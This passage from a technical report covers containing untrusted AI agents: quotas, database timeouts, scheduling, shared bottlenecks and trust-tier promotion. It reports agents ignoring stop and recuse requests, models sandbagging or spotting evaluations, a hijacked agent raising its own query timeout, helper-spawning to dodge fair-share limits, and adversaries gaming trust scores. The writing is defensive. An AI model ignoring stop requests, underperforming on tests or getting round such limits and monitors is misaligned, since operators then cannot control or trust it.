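An operator can also limit what is lost when a process is killed. In these runs, the agent program and its commands shared a container. If the agent's loop runs outside the sandbox, as it now does in Claude Cowork, a burst that exceeds the sandbox's cap may destroy the command and its unsaved work, but the agent keeps its context and can try again.

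### Requests an agent can ignore

Telling the analytics agent in its prompt to run no more than 500 queries a day does not enforce that limit. The agent may lose count or misjudge the instruction's importance, and a hijacked agent may ignore it.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how well agents follow such requests. It used the Recuse Signal, a line of text that a server sends to ask an agent to stay out, slow down, note a warning or stop what it is doing. In the main experiment on access, an agent logged in to a server to check its free disk space, and the signal appeared in the login message.

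Asking agents to slow down had no measurable effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, ran a single command in 19 of 20 trials with the request and 19 of 20 without it. This is weak evidence, because checking disk space takes only one command and leaves little to slow down. But Munirathinam points out that a model has no built-in measure of its own request rate, so there is little reason to expect better results on a longer task.

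Agents responded better to a request to stay out. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. A fifth model, Llama 3.3, rarely got as far as reading the message. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its prompt claimed that the owner had authorised the check, a claim an attacker could also make.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 trials, including 20 in which they acknowledged the request to stop. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20. In another test with six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials when given a stop signal, and took 195 further actions in total after it. Munirathinam then added a program around the agent's loop that checked for the signal and ended the loop itself, and all 120 agents stopped.

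The program was bound to succeed because the agent could not affect the outcome, so the result of 120 out of 120 mainly confirms that the software works. Most of the models are old, and newer ones may comply more often. But even if a model always followed its operator's requests, those requests would not bind an agent that an attacker controls.

Asking an agent to limit its queries is still useful alongside an enforced limit. If the analytics agent is told that it has 30 queries left, it can save some for the final answer. The retailer should keep the actual count in a gateway that the agent can't change.

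### Settings in real databases

Some database settings look like enforced limits, but the agent can change them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the retailer could write:

```
CREATE ROLE analytics_agent LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 4;
ALTER ROLE analytics_agent SET statement_timeout = '60s';
```

The connection limit lets the agent's account open at most four connections at once. Each connection runs one query at a time, so the limit also caps concurrent queries at four. PostgreSQL sets no connection limit by default, according to its *Role Attributes* page. The timeout stops any statement that runs longer than 60 seconds. It is also off by default, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL settings.

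An ordinary account can't raise its own connection limit. The timeout, however, is only a starting value for each session, and an agent that writes its own SQL can change it. Crunchy Data's *Control Runaway Postgres Queries With Statement Timeout* gives the command for raising it to 30 minutes, intended for the occasional long query:

```
SET statement_timeout = '30min';
```

The timeout therefore protects against accidents but not against a hijacked agent. Blocking SET commands would not be enough, because PostgreSQL also has a function that changes settings in an ordinary SELECT query. A safer method is to run a separate program, under an account the agent can't use, that cancels any of the agent's queries still running after 60 seconds.

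Databricks and Snowflake handle conflicting timeouts differently. In Databricks' *statement timeout*, a session's value overrides one set for the warehouse (the computing resources that run the queries) or the whole workspace, and the default is two days. Snowflake applies the lowest value, according to SELECT's *How to use Query Timeouts in Snowflake*. Its rule is better for an agent that writes its own SQL, because a session can shorten its warehouse's limit but can't extend it.

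Products also differ in when a query's timeout starts. In Amazon Redshift, *statement_timeout* includes the time a query spends waiting in the queue. Suppose ten 30-second queries arrive together at four free slots, with a timeout of 75 seconds. Eight of them finish within a minute. The last two start after 60 seconds and are cut off 15 seconds later, halfway through their run. An operator who reduces the number of slots may therefore have to lengthen this timeout or use one of Redshift's other limits, which count only execution time.

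Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* describes daily caps on the amount of data scanned in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. BigQuery checks the cap before a query runs, so an account with a 10 TB quota can't start an 11 TB query. ClickHouse counts some types of usage only when a query finishes, so the query that crosses the limit runs to the end and only later queries are rejected. If four large queries are running at once, all four can exceed the limit.

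BigQuery can cap how much data each project and each user processes per day. By default, a project can process 200 tebibytes a day, and users have no separate limit. If the retailer sets only a project cap, the analytics agent could use all of it, and BigQuery would then stop working for everyone in the project. The caps reset at midnight Pacific time, which is 8 a.m. in Britain for most of the year, so colleagues locked out at noon would have to wait until the next morning. A user cap prevents one agent from using the whole project's allowance, but ten accounts capped at 10 TB each could still use up a project limit of 50 TB.

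These caps apply only to BigQuery's on-demand pricing. Google Cloud notes that someone who reaches a cap can run the query from another project that has access to the same data and has quota left. The retailer should therefore make sure the agent's account can run queries in only one project.

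## Keeping trusted workloads from being starved

Several agents can each stay within their quotas and still use enough shared capacity between them to keep the refund agent waiting. How long it waits depends on how the retailer divides that capacity.

### Slowness, starvation and attack

An operator has to consider deadlines as well as starvation, which computer scientists often define as waiting forever. If the retailer's checkout page times out a database query after 200 milliseconds, an answer that takes 300 milliseconds arrives too late to use.

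The refund agent may be slow even when restricted agents aren't competing with it, because the customer has a long order history or the database is too small even for the trusted workloads. The retailer can find out by pausing the restricted pool for a few minutes. If the refund agent speeds up, it was competing with the restricted agents. If it stays slow, the retailer needs faster queries or a bigger database.

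Denial of service is deliberate starvation, but accidental starvation can look the same to the victim. Kubernetes (2020) warned that ordinary workloads could too easily overwhelm a cluster's control system, and that a few broken components could turn a local fault into an outage. Intent matters for the defence because a buggy agent may slow down when it gets an error message, while an attacker will look for a resource that has no limit.

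### Twenty agents within their quotas

Suppose the retailer's trusted workloads send 60 requests a second to a server that can handle 100 (all figures for this server are illustrative). Requests arrive at random, and their processing times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 milliseconds, so most are short and a few are long.

If the server holds L requests on average and handles μ a second, a new request takes an average of T = (L + 1)/μ seconds, counting its own processing. Little's law gives L = λT, where λ is the arrival rate. Combining the two gives

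T = 1/(μ − λ).

Trusted requests alone therefore take 1/(100 − 60) seconds, or 25 milliseconds. Now add untrusted agents, each with a cap of two requests a second, the same rate as the analytics agent's:

| Untrusted agents | Their combined requests per second | Average time for any request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 ms |
| 10 | 20 | 50 ms |
| 15 | 30 | 100 ms |
| 18 | 36 | 250 ms |
| 19 | 38 | 500 ms |
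| 20 | 40 | Grows without limit |

Every agent stays within its quota, but adding the nineteenth doubles the delay and adding the twentieth overloads the server. Per-agent quotas protect the refund agent only if the retailer also limits the number of agents, including helpers. Real traffic often comes in bursts, which would lengthen these delays.

### A shared queue, a fixed split and priority

Suppose the untrusted agents together send 35 requests a second. The retailer could put all requests in one queue, reserve 80% of the server for trusted requests, or always serve trusted requests first. When a trusted request arrives, a server using preemptive priority interrupts any untrusted request in progress and resumes it later.

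| Arrangement | Average trusted time, untrusted agents idle | Average trusted time, 35 untrusted requests a second | Trusted requests over 200 ms at that load | Average untrusted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared queue | 25 ms | 200 ms | 37% | 200 ms |
| Fixed 80/20 split | 50 ms | 50 ms | 1.8% | Grows without limit |
| Preemptive priority | 25 ms | 25 ms | 0.03% | About 500 ms |

The shared queue could also get worse than the table shows. If the checkout page resends every request that takes over 200 milliseconds, and the server still processes the originals, the extra 22 requests a second push the total to 117, more than the server can handle.

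The fixed split gives trusted requests a server that handles 80 a second, so they take 1/(80 − 60) seconds, or 50 milliseconds, whatever the untrusted agents do. But it wastes capacity, because the retailer has to turn away at least 15 untrusted requests a second while the trusted share has room for 20 more. If a sale raises trusted load to 90 a second, the trusted queue grows without limit even when no untrusted agent is running. Under priority, trusted requests would take 100 milliseconds at that load.

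Little's law explains the 500 milliseconds. Priority changes the order of the work but not the amount, so the server holds the same average number of requests as with a shared queue, 95 × 0.2 = 19. Trusted requests account for 60 × 0.025 = 1.5 of them. The other 17.5 are untrusted and arrive at 35 a second, so each takes half a second. That is a long time for a database lookup, but probably acceptable for the analytics agent.

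Giving trusted workloads priority requires a scheduler that they share with untrusted ones, so a scheduler failure affects both. The scheduler also has to set each request's priority from the sender's identity, because a hijacked agent would label its own requests urgent.

Time limits on untrusted requests help even when trusted requests go first, because many services can't interrupt a request once it has started. Trusted requests that merely go to the front of the queue take about 34 milliseconds, which is still good. If each untrusted request took exactly one second and another was always waiting, trusted requests would pile up while each untrusted one ran and would take about half a second on average.

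### Weighted sharing

Weighted sharing guarantees each group a portion of the capacity and lends out whatever the group isn't using. With weights of 80 and 20, and a scheduler that divides the server's time finely, trusted requests take between 25 and 50 milliseconds on average. When untrusted requests arrive at 35 a second, they take about 460 to 500 milliseconds, and the retailer turns none away. This comes close to combining the advantages of both arrangements, but it still needs a shared scheduler.

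Kubernetes uses a version of this to protect its control system. According to *API Priority and Fairness*, Kubernetes assigns each request to a priority level with its own limit on simultaneous requests. A level that isn't using its full limit can lend some of it to a busy level and take it back when its own demand returns. The operator sets how much each level may lend and borrow. A request that will return many objects counts as several requests, so an agent can't get round the limit by sending a few very large ones.

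The suggested settings put most programs running in pods at the same low priority level, probably including both the refund agent and the analytics agent, so the retailer would have to change those settings. The system doesn't cover some long-running requests, such as remote commands.

Within a priority level, Kubernetes tries to stop one sender from crowding out the rest. One way to do this is to give each sender a queue and serve the queues in turn, but Brooker (2026), in *SFQ*, points out that a service with many customers then needs many queues. Another method uses a fixed number of queues, assigns customers to them at random and reshuffles the assignments from time to time, so that no customer is stuck for long behind another who sends many requests. It works better still to assign each customer a few queues and add each request to the shortest of them.

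Brooker, an engineer at AWS, notes that this isolates customers well only if few of them are noisy. According to the Kubernetes documentation, when each sender gets eight of 128 queues, one heavy sender has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of crowding out a given light one. With 16 heavy senders, the chance rises to 2.7%, or to over 99% if each sender gets 12 of only 32 queues.

An agent that starts 16 helpers, each with its own account, could therefore defeat a scheme that worked well against a single runaway agent. Kubernetes can also treat everything that matches one rule as a single sender. The retailer could write one such rule to cover the whole restricted pool, so that an agent would gain nothing by starting more helpers.

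Priority can also fail when one request depends on another. Suppose the refund agent asks a fraud-checking service about an order, and the service looks up the customer in the same overloaded database under an ordinary account. The refund agent's request has high priority, but the lookup it depends on waits behind the analytics agent's queries. Engineers call this priority inversion. According to the Kubernetes project, such chains can even end in deadlock, where each request waits for another. One solution is to give the lookup a higher priority than the request that triggered it.

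### Dominant resource fairness

Weights are easy to apply to a single resource, but agents use several. One agent may need a lot of memory and little processor time, and another the reverse. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed comparing users by their dominant resource, the one they hold the largest fraction of. The scheduler then tries to equalise those fractions across users.

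In the original example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors, at 1/3 per task. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task for whichever user has the smaller dominant share:

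| Task started for | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors used | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

The processors are now full. A has three tasks and two-thirds of the memory, and B has two tasks and two-thirds of the processors. Giving each half of everything would have allowed only two full tasks for A and one for B.

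Ghodsi and colleagues also wanted a rule that users couldn't cheat, because they had seen people try. One cloud provider had separate quotas for two stages of data processing, and users who ran short in one stage disguised the work as the other. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, so some users ran programs that only kept the processor busy. The researchers argued that users gain nothing by overstating their needs under dominant resource fairness.

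Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, disputes this, reporting that users can get more resources by inflating their demands. The two results may rest on different assumptions, since the original analysis treats resources as infinitely divisible. An operator can avoid part of the problem by measuring what an agent uses instead of accepting the agent's own estimate, an option Ghodsi and colleagues mention.

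### Why an operator may prefer a cap

A fair scheduler may be wrong for an isolation pool even if no one can cheat it. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that each of n agents does at least as well as it would with 1/n of the resources. That share is half with two agents, but only 5% if the refund agent shares a system with 19 others. An agent that starts helpers can shrink everyone else's guarantee unless the scheduler counts the parent and its helpers as one agent.

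Dividing capacity among pools instead of agents, and giving the trusted pool a larger weight, solves that problem. But the restricted pool still gets a guaranteed share, even on the busiest day of the year, when the retailer might want the refund agent and the checkout to have all the capacity. Fair sharing suits customers who have each paid for a service, but the analytics agent isn't a paying customer, and a late sales report costs the retailer less than a failed checkout.

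A cap on the restricted pool may therefore suit the retailer better. In the queue example, suppose everyone shares one queue but the retailer limits untrusted agents to a combined 20 requests a second. At worst, trusted requests take 1/(100 − 80) seconds, or 50 milliseconds, the same as with the fixed split. When the untrusted agents are idle, trusted requests take 25 milliseconds because they can use the whole server. This setup only needs a limiter in front of the untrusted agents.

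The cap has to limit total work, though, not just the number of requests. If each untrusted request takes 20 milliseconds instead of 10, 20 a second use 40% of the server's capacity, and the queue grows without limit. The cap must also fall when trusted load rises, because the server can't handle 90 trusted and 20 untrusted requests a second. AWS warns that fixed limits waste capacity in quiet periods or fail to protect anyone in busy ones.

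If the cap falls to zero too often, the untrusted agents starve instead, and the retailer can't learn whether they deserve more trust. Operating systems often prevent starvation by raising a job's priority the longer it waits. In an isolation pool, that would eventually put untrusted work ahead of trusted work. A small guaranteed minimum, such as two requests a second for the whole pool, is safer because it never grows.

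### What separate machines still share

Running each pool on its own machines removes the competition for processors and memory, but leaves several other bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | How a restricted agent could starve the refund agent | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | It uses up the account's tokens for the minute | Reserved capacity for the refund agent |
| Database | It fills the database with slow queries | A read replica for the restricted pool |
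| Network | It downloads a large file through the same gateway | A bandwidth limit or a separate gateway |
| Account-wide quota | It starts sessions until the account reaches its limit | A separate account |
| Human reviewers | It submits more drafts than staff can check | A cap on drafts awaiting review |

AWS recommends a separate runtime, the service that hosts the agents, for each priority tier, and says the resulting pools "physically can't interfere with each other". But pools in the same account still share limits on sessions. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a default of 25 new sessions a second across all of an account's endpoints, and a maximum of 2,500 active sessions in most Regions (AWS's geographical areas). An agent that kept starting sessions at full speed would reach that maximum in 100 seconds, and the refund agent couldn't then start one. AWS will raise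 both limits on request, but the pools would still share them.

The agents also share the account's allowance of model tokens. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, each model has its own allowance in each Region, so the retailer could give the analytics agent a separate allowance by running it on a different model. To split one model's allowance among the three pools, the retailer would have to enforce the limits in its own gateway.

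Paying for priority doesn't fully prevent starvation. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes a Priority tier whose requests go ahead of those in the Standard tier and the cheaper Flex tier, but all three tiers share one quota. If the analytics agent uses up that quota with Flex requests, the refund agent's Priority requests could be refused before they reach the queue.

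Only the Reserved tier has separate capacity. A customer commits to it for one or three months and pays a fixed price whether or not it uses the tokens. The minimum is 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens a minute. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) explains that customers set the two amounts separately because some tasks, such as summarising, use many input tokens and few output tokens. The refund agent does too, since it reads long complaints and writes short decisions. If it needs more than its reservation, the extra requests go to the Standard tier, where they presumably compete again with requests from the analytics agent, so the retailer should size the reservation for a busy day rather than an average one.

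AWS also recommends an alarm that combines simultaneous requests, token rate and queue length into a contention score. When the score passes a threshold, the system automatically denies tools to low-priority agents. The guidance gives no measurements, but the queue example shows roughly what such an alarm could do. If untrusted load jumps to 50 requests a second, the server receives 110 and the backlog grows by 10 a second. If the alarm takes a minute to react, 600 requests will be waiting by then, and a new one will take about six seconds. Once the untrusted agents stop, the server clears the backlog in about 15 seconds.

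The alarm limits how long an overload lasts but doesn't prevent it, so the retailer still needs a cap. An agent that is denied tools may still be able to call its model, so the retailer should cut off its model access too.

### Eleven agents on one key

In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 Claude Code agents at once, all sharing one Anthropic key and one network proxy (*HIVEMIND*, 2026). Three agents failed, two when their connections dropped and one when it received a gateway error, and each lost about 45,000 tokens of work. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, but they don't report testing this. The shared proxy may also have caused some of the failures.

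They then built HiveMind, a proxy that sits between the agents and the model provider. It works as follows:

1. It limits how many requests are in progress at once and makes the rest wait.
2. It tracks the provider's rate limits and pauses agents before they reach them.
3. It adjusts the number of simultaneous requests. If responses are fast, the limit rises slowly. If they are slow or an error occurs, the limit halves. Internet connections have long used this method to avoid congestion.
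4. It gives each agent a token budget, warns the agent at 85%, and at 100% saves its state and stops it.
5. It puts urgent tasks first, and shorter tasks first among equally urgent ones.
6. If a request fails for a temporary reason, HiveMind sends it again after a delay, and the agent never sees the error.

The researchers tested HiveMind on a simulated model provider. With five agents, none failed with or without it. With 10 to 50 agents, 72–100% of them failed without HiveMind and 0–18% failed with it.

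The researchers switched off one part at a time in a scenario with 11 agents to find out which parts mattered. Seven agents died without retries, but none died when only the limit on simultaneous requests was removed. When that limit was the only part left on, nine died, although the researchers had expected it to be enough by itself.

Much of this result comes from the design of the simulation. In that scenario, 13% of requests failed at random, regardless of how many were in progress, and a simulated agent died at its first unrecoverable error. An agent that made ten calls without retries would have a 25% chance of surviving (0.87¹⁰), so limiting simultaneous requests could not have saved most agents that didn't retry. Small differences between the configurations also mean little, because the full system lost no agents in this comparison but 18% in the main test of the same scenario.

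Retries matter for real agents, which can lose a long task to one dropped connection. But if ten agents each receive an error and retry on their own at the same moment, they can overload the provider again. HiveMind handles the retries itself, adding a random delay and making each one wait for a free place like any other request.

For an isolation pool, the main gap in the HiveMind paper is that it doesn't report whether urgent agents kept working while others overloaded the system. Its tests with real models didn't settle this, because those models ran locally and queued requests without failing. HiveMind also offers its priority, budget and configuration settings as tools over MCP. The retailer would have to keep those tools away from the restricted agents, which could otherwise promote themselves in the queue.

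### Circuit breakers

HiveMind also has a circuit breaker, another of the stability patterns in Nygard's handbook. It stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing, which gives the service time to recover. The breaker opens when at least half of the requests in a 20-request window have failed. For the next ten seconds it refuses every request immediately. It then lets one through as a test, and either resumes normal service or waits again.

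A circuit breaker shared by all agents can itself starve the refund agent. If the analytics agent sends a stream of failing requests, the breaker opens and also refuses the refund agent's requests, even though those were succeeding. An attacker who had hijacked the analytics agent could do this on purpose.

Amazon's Mike Haken, quoted in InfoQ (2025), says the company avoids such side effects by usually giving its breakers a narrower scope than the whole service, because a service can fail for a single customer, machine or partition. The retailer could likewise give each pool its own breaker, so that the refund agent carries on when only the analytics agent is failing. Both breakers will still open soon if the model provider is down.

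### Pausing whole agents

An operator that runs its own model also has to protect the memory on its graphics processors, which agents share. As the model reads an agent's context, it caches intermediate results there so that it doesn't have to compute them again on the next turn. The cache grows with the context. When an agent pauses to use a tool, the server may discard that agent's cache to make room for others, then has to rebuild it when the agent returns. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, examined one heavily loaded system and found that this rebuilding took 49% of the total time. Adding more agents made the whole system slower.

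CONCUR limits the number of active agents instead of the number of requests. If the cache is less than 20% full, it lets in two more agents. If the cache is more than 50% full and its hit rate is below 20%, CONCUR halves the number of active agents. Otherwise it changes nothing. It pauses agents only between steps, so they keep their progress.

With 256 agents sharing eight processors, CONCUR cut the time to finish a batch from 1,480 to 362 seconds. A fixed limit on requests increased the time to 2,049 seconds because it delayed agents until the server had discarded their caches. CONCUR's thresholds need to be set carefully, because raising the upper one from 50% to 80% increased the time to 1,898 seconds, longer than with no control.

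Chen and colleagues designed CONCUR for large offline batches in which every agent matters equally, so it doesn't protect a trusted class. An operator could add that protection by pausing untrusted agents first. The retailer buys its model calls from AWS and can't see the cache, so it would have to rely on reserved capacity.

### Reviewers have queues too

Adding hardware can relieve most bottlenecks, but adding staff is harder. Suppose one employee can check 30 items an hour, and the refund agent sends 18 difficult cases an hour (illustrative figures). If the same formula applies, each case takes an average of five minutes from arrival to decision. If the inbox agent adds ten email drafts an hour to the same queue, the average rises to 30 minutes. Two more drafts an hour would make the backlog grow without limit.

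Overload also makes the reviews worse. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more prompts, so an attacker who controlled the inbox agent could hide one harmful draft among hundreds of harmless ones. The retailer could let the reviewer take refund cases first and allow the inbox agent no more than, say, 20 drafts awaiting review. At that limit, the agent has to stop drafting until the reviewer catches up.

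## Promotion and demotion between pools

When the retailer promotes an agent to a pool that requires fewer approvals, reviewers have less to check. The retailer therefore needs rules for how much good work earns a promotion and what causes a demotion.

### AWS's four tiers

In August 2026, AWS published a scheme that promotes and demotes agents by score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is a weighted average of five measures over the agent's last 50 actions:

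| Measure | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether results match what the operator expected |
| Safety | 20% | Whether the agent keeps to its boundaries and permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | How little its pattern of tool use drifts |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasons before acting and respects guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | How few retries and resources it wastes |

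The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with audits only afterwards |

Every agent starts on Probation. To move up, it needs a score 5 points above the bottom of the next tier and must keep that score for 50 actions. Each score covers the latest 50 actions, so a promotion depends on about 99 actions in total. The system demotes an agent immediately if its score drops below its tier's range, its safety measure falls below its own minimum, or the system detects a prompt injection.

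The 5-point margin prevents flapping, in which an agent whose score hovers around a boundary keeps gaining and losing permissions. An agent enters the Trusted tier at 76 and leaves it below 71. An agent at 73 could be in the Supervised or the Trusted tier, depending on which tier it was in before.

Safety needs its own floor because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose an agent scores 95 on everything except safety, where it scores 40. Its total is

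0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84,

which would earn it the Trusted tier. Even a safety score of zero would leave it with 76. The post gives no value for the floor, but a low one would do little. An agent with perfect marks elsewhere could keep full access with a safety score of 55.

Averages also respond slowly. If an agent that has been scoring 90 starts scoring 40 on every action, its average falls by one point per action, and it leaves the Trusted tier only after 20 bad actions. If those were £200 refunds, the retailer would have lost £4,000. If the safety measure is a plain average, one leaked customer list among 49 harmless actions still leaves it at 98. The retailer should demote an agent for some events, such as a leak, regardless of its score.

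AWS reports no outcomes from the scheme, so there is no evidence yet that agents in its higher tiers cause less harm, or that these weights are better than others. The weight on efficiency is hard to justify in a measure of trust, since a fast agent isn't necessarily safe.

### What a clean record proves

If each action has an independent chance p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest harm rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

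p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes 50 actions without causing harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate is still 5.8%. At that rate, an agent that made 500 refunds a day would make 29 harmful ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless actions, or about 4,700 actions if one of them causes harm. Short records also let many bad agents through, because an agent that causes harm in 1 of every 100 actions on average has a 60% chance of completing 50 without any.

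Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the actions are independent, conditions stay the same and somebody notices every harmful action. The analytics agent may send a dozen related queries to answer one question, so fifty clean queries might represent only four questions. If the retailer's checks catch only half of all harmful actions, it needs about 6,000 clean-looking actions instead of 3,000.

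Conditions also change whenever an agent gets a new model or a new kind of task. And an attacker can wait until the retailer has promoted the inbox agent before sending it anything hostile.

Attackers can also study the scoring rule. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested an adversary who knew the formula and kept every request within policy, and so never triggered the system's limits. A separate monitor detected the change because the limits were suddenly triggered less often. A sharp fall in refusals can therefore be a warning, even though it looks like good behaviour.

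### Tests that mimic real tasks

AWS mixes made-up cases, which it calls honeypots, into a small share of live traffic. For each case, the operator already knows which tools the agent should call and in what order. The system compares the agent's calls with that list and ignores the agent's wording, which varies from run to run. The retailer could send the refund agent a fake complaint with a hidden instruction to refund a different order, then check that the agent never tries to do so.

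Hiding tests in live work matters because an agent may behave better when it recognises a test. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of this and recommend varying when tests run and whether other agents are present. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which models detected evaluations or deliberately underperformed in them. To hide its tests, the retailer would need fake customers with believable addresses and order histories, and a payment function that reports success without moving money.

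Live tests accumulate slowly. If 1% of the refund agent's 500 daily cases are tests, it gets five a day and needs 600 days to reach 3,000. AWS also tests each new version before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release. These pre-release tests are quicker to run but easier for an agent to recognise. Both methods cover only the attacks that the testers anticipated.

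### Sudden and gradual decline

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde et al., 2026) simulated a rule that promotes agents slowly and restricts them immediately. Each agent had one of six levels of authority and a readiness score that combined trust, stability and risk. An agent rose a level after three consecutive readiness readings clearly above its current level. It lost authority only if its readiness fell by more than 0.1 in one step.

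The researchers ran 100 simulations in which readiness fell by about 0.3. They counted how many of the 20 steps in the decline phase the agent spent with more authority than its readiness justified, and compared the result with a rule that needed three readings to move in either direction:

| Rule | Sudden decline | Decline spread over 5–20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Slow promotion, instant restriction | 0.8 steps | 15.9–18.9 steps |
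| Three readings in either direction | 9.8 steps | About 10 steps |

The instant rule failed on gradual declines because they almost never produced a large enough drop in a single step. AWS's scheme avoids this problem by demoting at a fixed score, although its 50-action average delays demotion. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining both triggers but haven't tested this. Their simulation involved no real agents.

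*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a different method to make trust quick to lose. Each anomaly cuts an agent's score by 30%, while each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one anomaly, 0.39 after two and 0.27 after three. It loses write access after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox after the third. In the paper's banking example, sending money requires a score of 0.8, so one anomaly suspends payments until the agent has completed 79 normal calls.

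Quick demotion gives attackers a way to disrupt a service. AWS's scheme checks for known injection phrases and demotes an agent when it detects an attack. A customer who put such a phrase in a complaint might get the retailer's refund agent demoted, even if the agent would have ignored the phrase. The retailer could instead end that session, set the complaint aside for staff, and demote the agent only if it acted on the instruction.

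### Scores that fade with time

Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April. The toolkit has five tiers and uses trust scores from 0 to 1,000, which decay when an agent is idle. In the Microsoft blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026) writes that trust requires "ongoing demonstration, not a one-time grant".

The toolkit's documents disagree about how fast this should happen. Suppose an agent with 750 points, which puts it in the Trusted tier (700–899), does nothing for a 60-hour weekend:

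- Under Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, it keeps all 750, because decay starts only after seven idle days. Even a month off costs it at most 46 points.
- Under Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, it loses 2 points an hour and returns with 630, one tier lower.
- Under the code defaults in docs.rs' *agentmesh 3.2.2*, which multiply scores by 0.95 every hour, it would return with about 35.

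The two documents also differ on where new agents start. The specification gives them a score of 500, in the middle tier, while the blog post puts them in the lowest of four permission levels, for scores below 400. The documents may describe different versions, so an operator should check what the installed software does.

When an agent is idle, the operator has less recent evidence about it, but the agent hasn't necessarily become worse. Schachter's *Earned Autonomy*, a developer's account of a home-built system, describes separate measures of trust and uncertainty. The system counts successes and failures, starting at one each. Trust is the share of successes, and uncertainty is 2 divided by the total count. Counts of 9 successes to 1 failure and 90 to 10 both give a trust of 0.90, but the uncertainty is 0.20 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

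An agent can act without asking only if its trust is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is at most 0.15. After a week without use, its success and failure counts each shrink by 5% a day, but never below one. This increases uncertainty but barely changes trust. An agent with 48 successes and 2 failures would have to give notice of its actions again after about five idle weeks.

These thresholds are low for anything dangerous. A new agent meets them after 12 approvals in a row, which is consistent with a harm rate of up to 22%. Schachter adds a second check that holds back higher-stakes actions.

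### One kind of action at a time

Schachter keeps a separate record for each kind of task, because early versions with one score per agent let agents that had done well on routine work take new and riskier actions unasked. Fernandez found that a shared score could also make the system too strict. Frequent harmless requests in one area raised an agent's risk score elsewhere, so the system wrongly refused requests there. Counting separately for each combination of agent, permission and resource fixed this.

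Separate records fill up slowly. The retailer needs about 3,000 clean actions of each kind to show a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. It also has to decide what counts as success. Users of Schachter's system had been rewriting drafts before approving them, so the agents earned freedom for mediocre work. Now an approved draft counts as a full success only if the user leaves it unchanged. It counts as half a failure if the user rewrites more than 70% of it, and a dismissed draft counts as two failures. Schachter calls this the most useful feature of the system but gives no measurements.

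### Who signs off

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier work on its own. Promoting agents purely by score would fit poorly with that advice. The retailer could use the score to nominate agents for promotion and have a manager approve them, since promotions are rare enough to review each one properly.

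Demotion shouldn't wait for a manager, and the agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent that behaves unexpectedly. AWS also lowers an agent's score when human operators reject its proposals. If they reject 30%, its safety measure can't exceed 70. But this depends on attentive reviewers. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so with reviewers like them, an agent that proposed only dangerous commands could still have a safety measure of 86.

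### Chains of agents

When one agent asks another to act, AWS gives the action the lowest tier held by any agent in the chain. Suppose the analytics agent, on Probation, asks the refund agent, in the Trusted tier, to pay a customer. The payment counts as a Probation action, so the gateway blocks it. Without this rule, the analytics agent could use the refund agent's permissions just by asking.

The rule works only if each request carries a record of every agent that contributed to it. If the analytics agent leaves its request in a shared ticket and the refund agent picks it up later, the request that reaches the gateway may identify only the refund agent.

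Helpers create another loophole. If every new agent starts at 500 points, a demoted agent with 350 could start a helper with more trust than its own. Microsoft's specification calls this "trust washing" and allows helpers' scores to be capped at their parent's ceiling. The calibration guide starts a helper at 70% of its parent's score, so a parent with 900 points gets a helper with 630, whose own helper starts with 441.

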